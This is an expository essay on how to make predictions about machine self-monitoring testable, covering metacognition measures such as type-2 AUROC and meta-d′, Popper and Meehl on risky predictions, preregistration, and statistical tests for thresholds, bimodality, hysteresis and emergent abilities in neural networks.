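# Thresholds, lags and saturation: how to make predictions about machine self-monitoring testable

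## What does a prediction about machine self-monitoring claim?

Theories of consciousness try to explain what distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing, and are based mostly on findings about the human brain. Several describe consciousness as a form of information processing, so researchers can ask what they would predict about machines. Some of these predictions concern *self-monitoring*, a system's use of information about its own internal states or performance, for example to judge whether its answer is correct. A language model that answers a geography question and then gives a 60% chance that it is right monitors itself in this sense, provided that the figure varies with something in its own processing and isn't the same every time. The *first-order process* is the perception, decision or computation being monitored, which in this example is answering the question.

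Predictions about machine self-monitoring tend to describe a curve or an order of events in which monitoring appears abruptly, trails the process it monitors, or levels off. An invented example combines all three: "Once a network's shared workspace is large enough, it will begin to monitor itself; its monitoring will trail its competence and then level off." "Competence" here means performance on the first-order task, and "shared workspace" comes from global workspace theory, one of the four theories described below. The wording is too vague to test, but each part has a measurable counterpart.

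### Self-monitoring, global availability and experience

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Dehaene, Lau and Kouider argued that the word "consciousness" conflates two kinds of computation. The first is *global availability* (C1). Information is conscious in this sense when the whole system can use it, so that a person can recall it, act on it and talk about it. The second is *self-monitoring* (C2). Their example is a car whose low-fuel light comes on. In an ordinary car, the engine burns fuel as before and the car passes petrol stations, even if its navigation map lists them. With global availability, the navigation and the engine control could use the fuel signal too. For self-monitoring, the car would need a record of its own abilities, listing its subprograms with an estimate of how likely each is to succeed, and it would revise this record when a part fails.

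People can show either capacity without the other. Typists slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they do not notice the mistake, so some process has registered the error without making it available for report. People can also recall and report a memory without an accurate sense of how far to trust it, which results in false memories. Dehaene and colleagues point out that engineers can deliberately separate the two capacities by training a second network to predict how well a first one will perform. The first can be an ordinary image classifier with nothing resembling a workspace. Finding a workspace in a network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network monitors anything.

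Whether there is something it is like to be the system, and so whether it has experience, is a further question. Olivia Carter and six co-authors objected in a 2018 letter to *Science* that neither availability nor monitoring is necessary or sufficient for experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this objection assumes what it should prove, and offered the working hypothesis that experience is nothing more than the right combination of such processes. They rely on conditions such as blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of the visual field but can still locate objects there, while believing that they are guessing. Availability, monitoring and experience fail together in these patients, but this correlation in humans doesn't settle what to conclude about a machine into which someone has deliberately built one of the functions.

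Even in humans, a measure of monitoring is an uncertain guide to experience. In *How to measure metacognition* (psychologists' term for self-monitoring), Fleming and Lau (2014) describe a person who vividly hallucinates a target and is therefore confidently wrong. This person's confidence would be a poor guide to correctness, but they would still be having an experience. Some work on AI leaves the question of experience out. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, review awareness as a measurable functional capacity and hold that a computational self-model is not the same as subjective self-awareness. Self-monitoring as defined above is also a measurable functional capacity, so a prediction about it can succeed or fail whether or not the machine has experiences.

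### What four theories imply about self-monitoring

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel, and a workspace of limited capacity. Pieces of information compete to enter the workspace, and the winner becomes available to all the processors at once. Neuroscientists call the sudden, self-sustaining spread of the winning signal *ignition*. A confidence signal that enters the workspace can persist, inform planning and be reported to other people, but the theory does not imply that a workspace generates such a signal. Dehaene and colleagues, who hold the theory, say that the workspace reduces many parallel probabilistic computations to a single sample, so information about uncertainty is often lost and people end up overconfident. Anyone who claims that a larger workspace brings self-monitoring is therefore adding to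 the theory.

Higher-order theories link consciousness and self-monitoring most closely. On these theories, a mental state such as seeing red is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state, so a conscious system must monitor itself in some form. But representing oneself as seeing red is different from estimating whether one's answer "red" is correct. On many versions, the higher-order representation can itself be mistaken, so a system could be conscious without monitoring itself accurately.

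The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory starts from the control of attention. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, use it as a worked example of how to get from a function to a mechanism. Awareness of a thing appears to matter for controlling attention to it. The theory explains this with a simplified internal model of the system's own attention, which also supplies what the system reports about being aware. This implies that the system monitors its attention, but whether its confidence follows correctness is a separate question. In the experiments that Thorat and Chopra reviewed, awareness was more clearly linked to attentional control than to the evaluation of one's own performance.

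Integrated information theory, proposed by Giulio Tononi, implies nothing about self-monitoring. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts constrain one another as a single whole, which depends on the system's physical cause-and-effect structure, not its function. Estimating its own errors, even perfectly, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to score high on this measure. Dehaene and colleagues reject purely information-theoretic definitions because they want the nature and depth of the information to count. The core statements of the four theories don't specify how monitoring should develop relative to competence while a network trains.

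### From theory to verdict

To test a theory about brains on a network, an experimenter first needs a *bridging assumption*, a premise that links the theory's concept to something measurable in the network. For the invented prediction, the assumption might be that the layer through which all the network's modules exchange information counts as the workspace, and that the number of units in that layer is the workspace's size. The next step is a *measure*, a number that stands in for the process and that the experimenter computes from the network's behaviour or internal activity. Before anyone sees the data, the experimenter also sets a *criterion* for which results would support the prediction, refute it or leave it undecided. An experiment can produce a *verdict* only after these three steps.

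A process is easy to confuse with the outcome from which an experimenter infers it. Thorat and Chopra separate the two and warn of a confound that applies equally to machines. If people make better use of a stimulus when they are aware of it, the reason may only be that they received more information about it. Similarly, a network with a bigger workspace may judge its answers more accurately only because its answers are better.

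A criterion also needs to state the *smallest effect that counts*, the size below which an observed difference gives the prediction no support. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested three language models from 2025 on 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task, enough to make trivial differences statistically significant. They therefore set a range of differences too small to matter in practice. The smallest effect that counts is the edge of such a range. When the task was to tell whether a sentence came from an oral or a written source, GPT-5's monitoring score exceeded Mistral-Medium-2508's by 0.09. This difference was statistically reliable, but they still classed it as practically inconclusive.

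### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose two language models answer a set of questions and are then asked whether each of their answers was correct. The first says yes after 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its errors, the second after 60% and 15%. The first model endorses far more of its correct answers, but only because it says yes to nearly everything, so a yes from the second is much better evidence that an answer is correct. *Sensitivity* is how well a system tells two conditions apart, here its correct and incorrect answers. *Response bias* is how readily it says yes whatever the condition. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a model's judgements of its own answers along these lines, with the share of yes responses after correct answers as the hit rate and the share after errors as the false-alarm rate.

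Signal detection theory, a standard tool of perception research, separates the two mathematically. It assumes that each trial yields a noisy internal quantity, the evidence, which tends to be higher in one condition than in the other, and that the system says yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation:

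d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the normal curve. Moving the cut-off changes both rates and leaves d′ where it was.

This works tolerably well for first-order decisions, where the two conditions are states of the world such as "signal present" and "signal absent", but badly for judgements about one's own answers. Fleming and Lau explain that if the evidence for the first-order decision follows normal curves of equal width, the evidence on correct trials and on errors cannot also follow such curves, so the result again depends on bias. Researchers therefore often use a measure that does not assume any particular shape for the distributions.

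### Type-2 AUROC

The *type-2 AUROC* is the probability that confidence is higher on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen error. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about the system's own answers, not the outside world. For example, suppose a network gives confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three correct trials and 0.7 and 0.3 on two errors. Pairing every correct trial with every error makes six pairs. The correct trial has the higher confidence in all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the type-2 AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, and a value of 0.5 is chance.

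The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", comes from an equivalent construction. It takes each confidence level in turn as the lowest that counts as "high", and plots the share of correct trials that count as high against the share of errors that do. At 0.8, two of the three correct trials count as high and neither error does. At 0.7, one of the two errors also counts. The area under the curve through all such points is again 5/6.

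The area depends only on the order of the ratings. If the network lowered every rating by 0.2, its average confidence would drop from 0.66 to 0.46, but the area would stay the same. Servajean and Servajean give an extreme case, a participant who assigns 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every error. This participant has perfect sensitivity but is enormously overconfident about errors. *Calibration*, how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy, is a separate property, so anyone making a prediction about "monitoring" has to specify which of the two they mean.

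### What meta-d′ corrects

Type-2 AUROC has a serious drawback for comparing systems or stages of training. It rises as the first-order task gets easier, even if the monitoring hasn't changed. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half the answers are right, all by luck, and the person has no information that distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. As the evidence improves, errors come increasingly from trials with weak evidence and correct answers from trials with strong evidence, so the two become easier to tell apart. The table gives the values for an ideal observer who faces two equally likely stimuli with equal, normally distributed noise and bases confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off.

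| d′ | First-order accuracy | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The observer wastes no evidence in any row. A researcher who looked only at the last column would nevertheless see monitoring emerge and grow.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised *meta-d′* to deal with this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. It has the same units as d′, so one can divide it by the d′ of the first-order task. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence available for the decision, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence was lost before the confidence judgement. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency.

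Dividing meta-d′ by d′ is needed to correct for accuracy, since meta-d′ alone also rises with it. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large sets of human data. Between the hardest and the easiest conditions, type-2 AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47, while the ratio fell by 0.18, a slight over-correction. Rahnev also found that estimates from 50 trials were too noisy to use and recommends at least 100. Using the ratio can considerably change how language models compare. When Servajean and Servajean had models detect whether a "the" was missing from a sentence, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either of the other models, but its advantage in the ratio was practically inconclusive.

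Meta-d′ needs a first-order task with two alternatives, and many questions people ask language models don't have that form. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that if an analyst applies it anyway by treating correctness itself as the signal to be detected, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of counts, and their ratio is close to 1 almost regardless of the model. For open-ended factual questions, Cacioli instead reports type-2 AUROC and the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. These measures still depend on accurate grading. Earlier versions of the study found that, across four small models, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. But the automatic scorer was rejecting correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After the scorer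 was fixed, Mistral-7B fell from the highest type-2 AUROC of the four (0.855) to the third highest (0.792), and the inverse relation with accuracy weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

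## Why can a vague prediction survive any result?

The invented prediction is that monitoring begins once the workspace is "large enough", lags behind competence and then levels off. Suppose an experimenter tests this by training networks with workspaces of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units and measuring each network's type-2 AUROC at the end of training. The table shows three possible results, each incompatible with the other two.

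| Workspace units | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Steady rise | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| No monitoring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A defender of the prediction could call any of these results a success. If there is a jump, the defender can say that 32 units was "large enough" and that monitoring levelled off straight afterwards. If there is a steady rise, "large enough" can mean the size at which monitoring becomes useful, perhaps at a score of 0.65, and the levelling-off will come with workspaces bigger than anyone has tried. If there is no monitoring, even 64 units was too few. If every network had scored 0.75, the defender could say that four units was already enough.

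The word "trail" is just as vague. If monitoring appears later in training than competence, it trails by some number of training steps. If it appears earlier, the defender can point out that within a single trial the network computes its confidence in a later layer than its answer. If it never appears, the defender can say it is still behind.

Published work has the same problem. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, describes ignition as consistent with both a collapse after an artificial agent's whole workspace is removed and a graded decline after only part of it is removed. Each of these readings can be honest and is a fair use of the words. But if the theory's defender can choose among them after seeing the data, no result of the experiment could have counted against the theory.

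### Popper and Meehl on risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled being troubled in Vienna in 1919 by how followers of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler saw confirmations of their psychological theories everywhere. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain.

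Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly displaced in photographs taken during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no displacement, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory rules out certain results, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. On this view, a confirmation counts only if people would have expected a different result without the theory. He called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail.

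A claim can also be impossible to refute because nobody can measure what it describes. In *Predictions and Deductions about Consciousness*, David Gamez calls claims about the experience of bats or robots "deductions" and uses "predictions" only for claims that researchers can check against a believable report of experience. Self-monitoring can be measured, so if a claim about it cannot fail, the problem is its wording.

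In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1978) turned Popper's point into a matter of degree, so that a test is stronger the more outcomes it rules out. Suppose Meehl has a theory of climate and predicts that it will rain at some time next April. Nobody will be impressed when it does. Nor will they be impressed if he correctly predicts more rain in April than in May, even if the difference is statistically significant. If he correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days, they may think he was lucky. But if he correctly names the seven days, they should start to take the theory seriously, because there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty. Predicting how many inches will fall on each of them would be riskier still.

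Like the comparison of April with May, many predictions in psychology are only that one group will score higher than another, or that one quantity will rise with another. Meehl (1967) pointed out that almost any two groups differ slightly in almost any respect, so a large enough study will nearly always find a significant difference in one direction or the other. A theory with no merit then has about an even chance of having predicted the right direction. A more precise experiment is thus easier for a theory to pass in psychology, but harder in physics, where theories usually predict numerical values.

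### What a success is worth

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to calculate how much a success should count. It requires a rival hypothesis, for example that monitoring improves smoothly with workspace size and has no threshold. The odds on the theory are its probability divided by the rival's. After a result,

new odds = old odds × P(result | theory) / P(result | rival),

where P(result | theory) is the probability of the result if the theory is true. Let the result be simply that the data fell among the outcomes the prediction permits. The theory can give this a probability of at most 1. If the rival gives it a probability of 0.9, success multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. Someone who considered only these two hypotheses, and thought them equally likely, would go from 50% confidence in the theory to about 53%. If the rival gives the permitted outcomes a probability of 0.1, success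 multiplies the odds by up to 10, and the same person would go to 91%.

A prediction that allows every row of the table above would almost certainly succeed even if a rival hypothesis were true, so its success barely changes the odds of the original hypothesis against that rival. If a directional prediction would succeed half the time under the rival, its success can at most double those odds.

A failure also counts more against a theory when the prediction was risky. Suppose the theory, allowing for some noise, gives the permitted outcomes a probability of 0.95. A failure then halves the theory's odds relative to its rival if the rival gives those outcomes a probability of 0.9 (0.05/0.10), but divides the odds by 18 if the rival gives them 0.1 (0.05/0.90).

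These probabilities depend on the rival explanation as well as the prediction. An experimenter can estimate them by simulation, for example by generating thousands of data sets in which monitoring rises smoothly, adding realistic noise, and counting how many appear to show a jump. A successful prediction of a jump may be strong evidence against smooth growth but no evidence against another explanation, such as a fault in the measure.

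A numerical prediction can also exclude less than it seems to. Type-2 AUROC runs from 0 to 1, so a prediction of "between 0.55 and 0.85" rules out 70% of the scale. But if similar networks have always scored between 0.5 and 0.9, the prediction covers three-quarters of the range that was plausible beforehand. Meehl called this range the *Spielraum*, German for "leeway". *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* recommends judging a prediction's precision against it.

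### How undeclared choices produce successes

Even a prediction that rules out many results can be shielded from failure during the analysis. Testing whether monitoring trails competence requires an *onset rule*, which defines when a process counts as having begun. Suppose that over 10,000 training steps a network's accuracy rises linearly from 0.50 to 0.90, while its type-2 AUROC rises linearly from 0.50 to 0.70. If a process begins when its curve reaches 0.60, competence begins at step 2,500 and monitoring trails it, beginning at step 5,000. If the rule is instead that a process begins when its curve has completed half of its total rise, both begin at step 5,000 and there is no lag. An experimenter who has not declared a rule in advance can try both and report the one that supports the prediction.

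Each additional test is another chance to succeed by luck. By the usual convention, a test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result when there is no real effect. If someone runs 15 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that all 15 come out negative is 0.95 to the power of 15, or 46%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 54%. Luck and Gaspelin (2017), in *How to Get Statistically Significant Effects in Any ERP Experiment*, checked this formula for research on event-related potentials (ERPs), voltages recorded from the scalp in response to a stimulus. They simulated 10,000 experiments without any real effects and applied a common analysis that involves 15 tests. At least one test was significant in 53.3% of the experiments.

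Three measures of monitoring combined with five onset rules would also make 15 analyses. Because these would all use the same data, they would tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one false positive would be lower than the 54% expected from 15 independent analyses. If all 15 always agreed, it would be 5%. The real chance would lie between these two figures, and readers could not work it out without knowing what the experimenter had tried.

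An experimenter can get the same inflation while running only a few tests. Luck and Gaspelin took recordings from 12 people and randomly split each person's 640 trials into 512 "non-repetitions" and 128 "repetitions". The labels were arbitrary, so there was no real difference to find. They then looked at the average curves, picked the time windows and electrodes where the two sets seemed to diverge, and tested those. Several effects were significant, and together they would have made it believable that the brain detects a repeated stimulus within about 100 milliseconds. A researcher studying a network would make the same mistake by plotting its training curves before choosing the layer, the checkpoints and the onset rule.

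An onset rule declared in advance can still be a bad one. Brain researchers often count an effect as real once enough adjacent time points are significant. According to *The electrophysiology of language production*, they will get too many false positives if they set the required number incorrectly.

### Forbidden outcomes and three verdicts

The most direct fix is to name the outcomes that would count against the prediction. The part about size could read, "Networks with 64 workspace units will have a higher type-2 AUROC than equally accurate networks with 16 units." This rules out a difference of zero and any difference in the other direction. It still allows a difference of 0.001, which would be statistically significant in a large enough experiment. So the prediction also needs to state the smallest difference that counts, such as 0.05.

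The experimenter can then compare this value with the 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of values that the data leave open. There are three possible verdicts:

| Confidence interval | Position relative to 0.05 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.14 | entirely above | supported |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | entirely below | refuted |
| 0.02 to 0.09 | on both sides | undecided |

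The second interval excludes zero, so this result would have been a success under the original wording, but it is a failure once the prediction includes a smallest effect that counts. Including that minimum also fixes a problem Meehl found in psychology, where a bigger experiment was more likely to confirm a prediction even if the true difference was trivial. More data make the interval narrower, so a bigger experiment is now more likely to refute the prediction when the true difference is trivial.

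"Undecided" has to be a separate verdict because a small experiment produces wide intervals. Without it, a critic could call a lack of data a refutation, and a defender could call it "consistent with" the theory. It is also the right verdict if the networks never learned the first-order task, because they then had no competence to monitor. Before starting, the experimenter can calculate how many networks are needed to make an undecided result unlikely.

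All of this depends on the experimenter not changing the rules later. In *preregistration*, researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect data, stating the measure, the onset rule, the smallest effect that counts and the conditions for each verdict. Preregistration offers less protection with small networks than with human participants, because a researcher can train twenty networks privately and then register the plan that worked. It also can't stop a theory's defender from blaming a bridging assumption when the prediction fails.

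Replication helps guard against private trial runs, because a second group can train new networks from new random starting points and apply the same plan. Luck and Gaspelin consider replication the most important safeguard, but 12 of 14 ERP papers they examined from the first half of 2015 reported only one experiment.

### The case for loose predictions

These requirements may be too strict for a young field. None of the theories of consciousness described earlier implies a difference of 0.05 or a workspace of 32 units, so the experimenter has to invent such numbers. If the prediction then fails, that may be stronger evidence against the chosen number than against the theory. A researcher intent on finding a jump between 16 and 32 units may also overlook that monitoring rises and then falls.

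In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) agrees with Meehl's diagnosis but doesn't want psychologists to respond by building precise models like those of physics. He thinks such models grossly oversimplify people, and that nobody expects them to fit. He would rather researchers build the best model they can and collect data until they can improve it. Even Popper thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology.

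A prediction can be risky without a number taken from the theory. When a theory doesn't yield a number, Meehl recommended predicting ranges, rank orders or the shapes of curves. For example, a researcher might predict that monitoring will begin after competence in at least 15 of 20 networks. If the order in each network were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 2%, so a success would multiply the odds against the coin-toss hypothesis by up to 48. The figure of 15 comes from the laws of chance, so the researcher doesn't need to know how long the lag should be.

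When even the order would be guesswork, it makes sense to train some networks, plot everything and see what turns up, as long as the researcher labels the work as exploratory. A jump at 32 units would be worth reporting as an observation that suggests a prediction. Luck and Gaspelin similarly advise treating unpredicted effects as merely suggestive until someone replicates them. The data that suggested the prediction cannot also test it. The researcher chose the permitted outcomes to include that result, so the data were certain to fit the prediction whichever hypothesis was true, and the fit does not change the odds between the hypotheses. A new set of networks can test the prediction because their results might not fit it.

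## What counts as a threshold transition?

A *threshold transition* is a change between two distinct regimes over a narrow range of the manipulated variable, rather than a smooth rise. If type-2 AUROC in the invented experiment jumps from 0.50 to 0.75 between 16 and 32 workspace units, we would naturally say that monitoring has a threshold there. But researchers use the word "threshold" for at least five different claims, and a result that refutes one may be compatible with the others.

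### A cut-off or a steep curve

A car's low-fuel light comes on abruptly while the fuel runs down smoothly, so its threshold is only a *cut-off* applied to a continuous quantity. A language model that adds "I'm not sure" whenever its confidence is below 0.5 has a threshold in this sense. So does an experimenter's rule that a network "monitors itself" once its type-2 AUROC passes 0.6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how such a cut-off can make large models appear to gain abilities suddenly. If a score grows slowly with the logarithm of model size, a yes-or-no measure of whether it has passed a given cut-off will jump from 0 to 1 at one particular size.

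A jump produced only by a cut-off is not a threshold transition, because the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The cut-off explanation is wrong if the quantity itself jumps at the same point, or if the jump stays where it is when the experimenter moves the cut-off.

People also speak of a threshold when a curve is steep but smooth. The usual model is the logistic curve,

y = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(x − x₀))),

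where x is the manipulated variable, x₀ is the midpoint of the rise and β sets its slope. The curve has completed 10% of its rise when β(x − x₀) = −ln 9, and 90% when β(x − x₀) = ln 9. The distance between these two points, the 10–90% width, is therefore 2 ln 9 / β, or 4.39/β.

Let x be the workspace size measured in doublings. With β = 8, the width is 0.55 of a doubling, for example from 19 to 27 units. With β = 1, it is 4.39 doublings, which is more than the whole range from 4 to 64 units. Neither curve has a point where one regime ends and another begins, so anyone predicting a steep rise has to specify the largest width that still counts as steep. The prediction fails if the confidence interval for the width lies entirely above that value.

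The prediction also has to name the scale on which the experimenter will measure the width, because a steady rise can look like a late surge on an axis of doublings. If monitoring improves by the same amount with every unit added between 4 and 64, then 53% of the improvement comes in the last doubling, from 32 to 64.

### Comparing a step with a smooth curve

To tell whether a rise is a step or just steep, an experimenter can fit both shapes and see which better predicts new results. A step has three free parameters: the low level, the high level and the point where it switches. The logistic curve also has β, and with a large enough β it is practically a step, so it will fit any data about as well as a step does, or better. A fair comparison therefore needs *held-out data*, which play no part in the fitting. For example, the experimenter could fit both curves to 15 of the 20 networks at each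 size, predict the scores of the other five and compare the errors, then repeat with different networks held out. If the rise is gradual, the step will miss the intermediate scores. A tie shows only that any smooth part of the rise is too narrow for the experiment to detect.

This comparison needs network sizes inside the transition. At 16 and 32 units, a logistic curve with β = 8 and a midpoint of about 23 units gives scores of 0.505 and 0.745. Ordinary noise would hide the difference between these scores and the 0.50 and 0.75 of a step. At 20, 24 and 28 units the curve gives 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73, whereas a step can give only 0.50 or 0.75. So once a coarse sweep has located the rise, the experimenter should train new networks at closely spaced sizes around it, with gaps well below the largest width that the prediction allows.

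*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how easily results from a few widely spaced model sizes can mislead. It tests the prediction that a measure of emotional calibration grows gradually with the size of a language model, and reports it as "definitively falsified" because neighbouring sizes differed by more than a set amount. But the curve fitted within one model family used only three sizes, of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A smooth curve can also rise a long way between 9 and 27 billion, so large differences between neighbouring sizes aren't evidence of a break.

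### Two clusters of responses

Suppose an experimenter trains 100 networks with 24 workspace units each. The networks differ only in their *random seed*, the number that determines things like their starting weights and the order of their training data. If about half score near 0.50 and half near 0.75, with almost none in between, the scores form two clusters, and the average of about 0.625 is not a typical score.

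Clusters in the scores at one network size are weak evidence of how the average changes across sizes. The share of networks in the upper cluster could grow slowly from 10% at 8 units to 90% at 64, and the average would then rise slowly even though each network either monitors itself or doesn't. A claim of two clusters fails if most networks score close to the average at the sizes where the average is about halfway between its lowest and highest values.

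One test uses a *mixture model*, which treats the scores as draws from two bell curves and estimates the centre, spread and share of each. The experimenter then checks whether two bell curves predict the scores of held-out networks better than one. A better prediction isn't conclusive, because two bell curves also fit a single lopsided cluster better than one does. Two bell curves of equal size and spread merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

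The *dip test*, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, does not assume bell curves. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between the two in the share of scores below any given value. If that difference is bigger than samples from a single-peaked distribution usually produce, the scores probably form more than one cluster.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, applied this test to 80 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy, then trained it on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The copies' scores formed clusters. Some copies never learned the answer format and scored near 0%, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing.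 The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the correct answer, and the dip test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). By contrast, the distribution of the models' loss on their training text had a single smooth peak.

With few networks, failing to find a dip is only weak evidence against two clusters. The experimenter can simulate two clusters as far apart as predicted and check how often the test would detect them. Each network size should also be tested separately, since pooling 8-unit and 64-unit networks could produce two clusters even if monitoring rose smoothly. Networks that never learned the first-order task will have a type-2 AUROC near 0.5, so a split between networks that learned the task and those that didn't can look like a split in monitoring.

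### Bifurcations and hysteresis

A *bifurcation*, in the sense that matters here, is a change in the number of a system's stable states. A standard example is

dx/dt = h + x − x³,

where x is the system's activity relative to some middle level and h is its input. When h is below −0.385, activity always settles at a low level. When h is above 0.385, it always settles at a high level. In between, both levels are stable. If the input rises slowly from a low value, activity stays low until h passes 0.385 and then jumps. If the input falls again, activity stays high until h drops below −0.385. This dependence on the system's history is *hysteresis*.

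Ignition can be a bifurcation of this kind. According to *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026), ignition in neural models of the workspace can correspond to a change from a low-activity state to a stable high-activity one. *The Ignition Index* (2026) also calls ignition a "sharp bifurcation", but describes it with a logistic curve, which does not by itself show how many stable states there are.

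To test for two stable states, the experimenter starts the system once from low and once from high activity, with the same input, and waits for it to settle each time. If both starts lead to the same state at every level of input, the claim of two stable states has failed. The wait is needed because a sluggish system with only one stable state also lags behind a changing input, which looks like hysteresis. But if the wait is too long, a random disturbance can push a noisy system from one stable state to the other, making two stable states look like one. Some bifurcations produce no hysteresis, so the prediction has to specify the kind of bifurcation.

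The test also requires a system that retains information over time. A language model can show hysteresis because its earlier output remains in its context, but an image classifier that computes each answer from scratch cannot show it from one image to the next.

### Transitions that sharpen with size

In physics, a *phase transition* such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is smooth, and its width shrinks toward zero as the system grows. Calling a change in a network a phase transition in this strict sense is therefore a claim about networks of several sizes. The claim fails if the width stays the same, grows, or levels off above zero as networks get larger.

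Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers. They added noise to the images in up to 5,000 small steps, until accuracy fell from good to nothing, and found that the width of this transition shrank as a power of the model's size. In the theory they borrow from physics, the width is proportional to L^(−1/ν), where L is the size of the system and ν is a constant to be estimated. If ν were 2, a model four times as large would have a transition half as wide. They lacked the computing power to test enough kinds of model to find out whether different designs follow the same law.

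The invented prediction already uses a size as its manipulated variable, so anyone claiming that the transition sharpens would have to name a second size, such as the number of units outside the workspace, and show that the transition's width shrinks as that number grows.

The location of a transition can depend on how it is measured. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later, suddenly, gets new ones right. They trained 30 small networks to add numbers modulo 97. The networks differed most in the overall size of their weights at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but their average accuracy on new examples rose fastest at epoch 145. Either epoch could reasonably be called the location of the transition. Chen and colleagues also caution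 that the terms they take from thermodynamics are only effective descriptions of the training runs.

### How averaging hides a step

Suppose ten networks each jump from 0.50 to 0.75 during training, one at step 1,000, another at step 2,000 and so on up to step 10,000. Their average rises by 0.025 every 1,000 steps, almost in a straight line. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the networks have no threshold.

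Real networks do vary in this way. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with many saved checkpoints. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 training steps apart. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and in some of the smaller models it never came. Because the jump can also come at different times for different questions within one network, Baherwani and colleagues followed one question at a time.

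When the variable changes within a network, as training time does, the researcher can fit each network's curve separately and report the width of each transition. Aligning the curves at their largest increases before averaging them will produce a step even if no curve has one, because noise gives every curve a largest increase somewhere. It is safer to locate each jump with half of the test questions and plot the scores on the other half.

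Each network has only one workspace size, however, so it has no curve of its own across sizes. Zhao and colleagues note that reusing a seed doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another. The only sign of all-or-nothing learning here is the spread of scores among networks of the same size.

### How scoring creates a jump

A score can also make a smooth improvement look like a jump. Suppose a language model must produce a 20-token answer and gets credit only if every token is correct. If token errors are independent, its chance of success is its per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power.

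| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.05 and then by 0.04, but the all-or-nothing score rises by 0.24 and then by 0.46. A test of self-monitoring that gave credit only when a model correctly judged all 20 of its own answers would exaggerate progress in the same way.

A short test can miss a weak ability entirely. A model that succeeds 0.2% of the time will score exactly zero on 82% of tests with 100 questions. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) samples a very large number of answers to avoid this problem, and reports that small models show consistent improvements, which ordinary tests miss.

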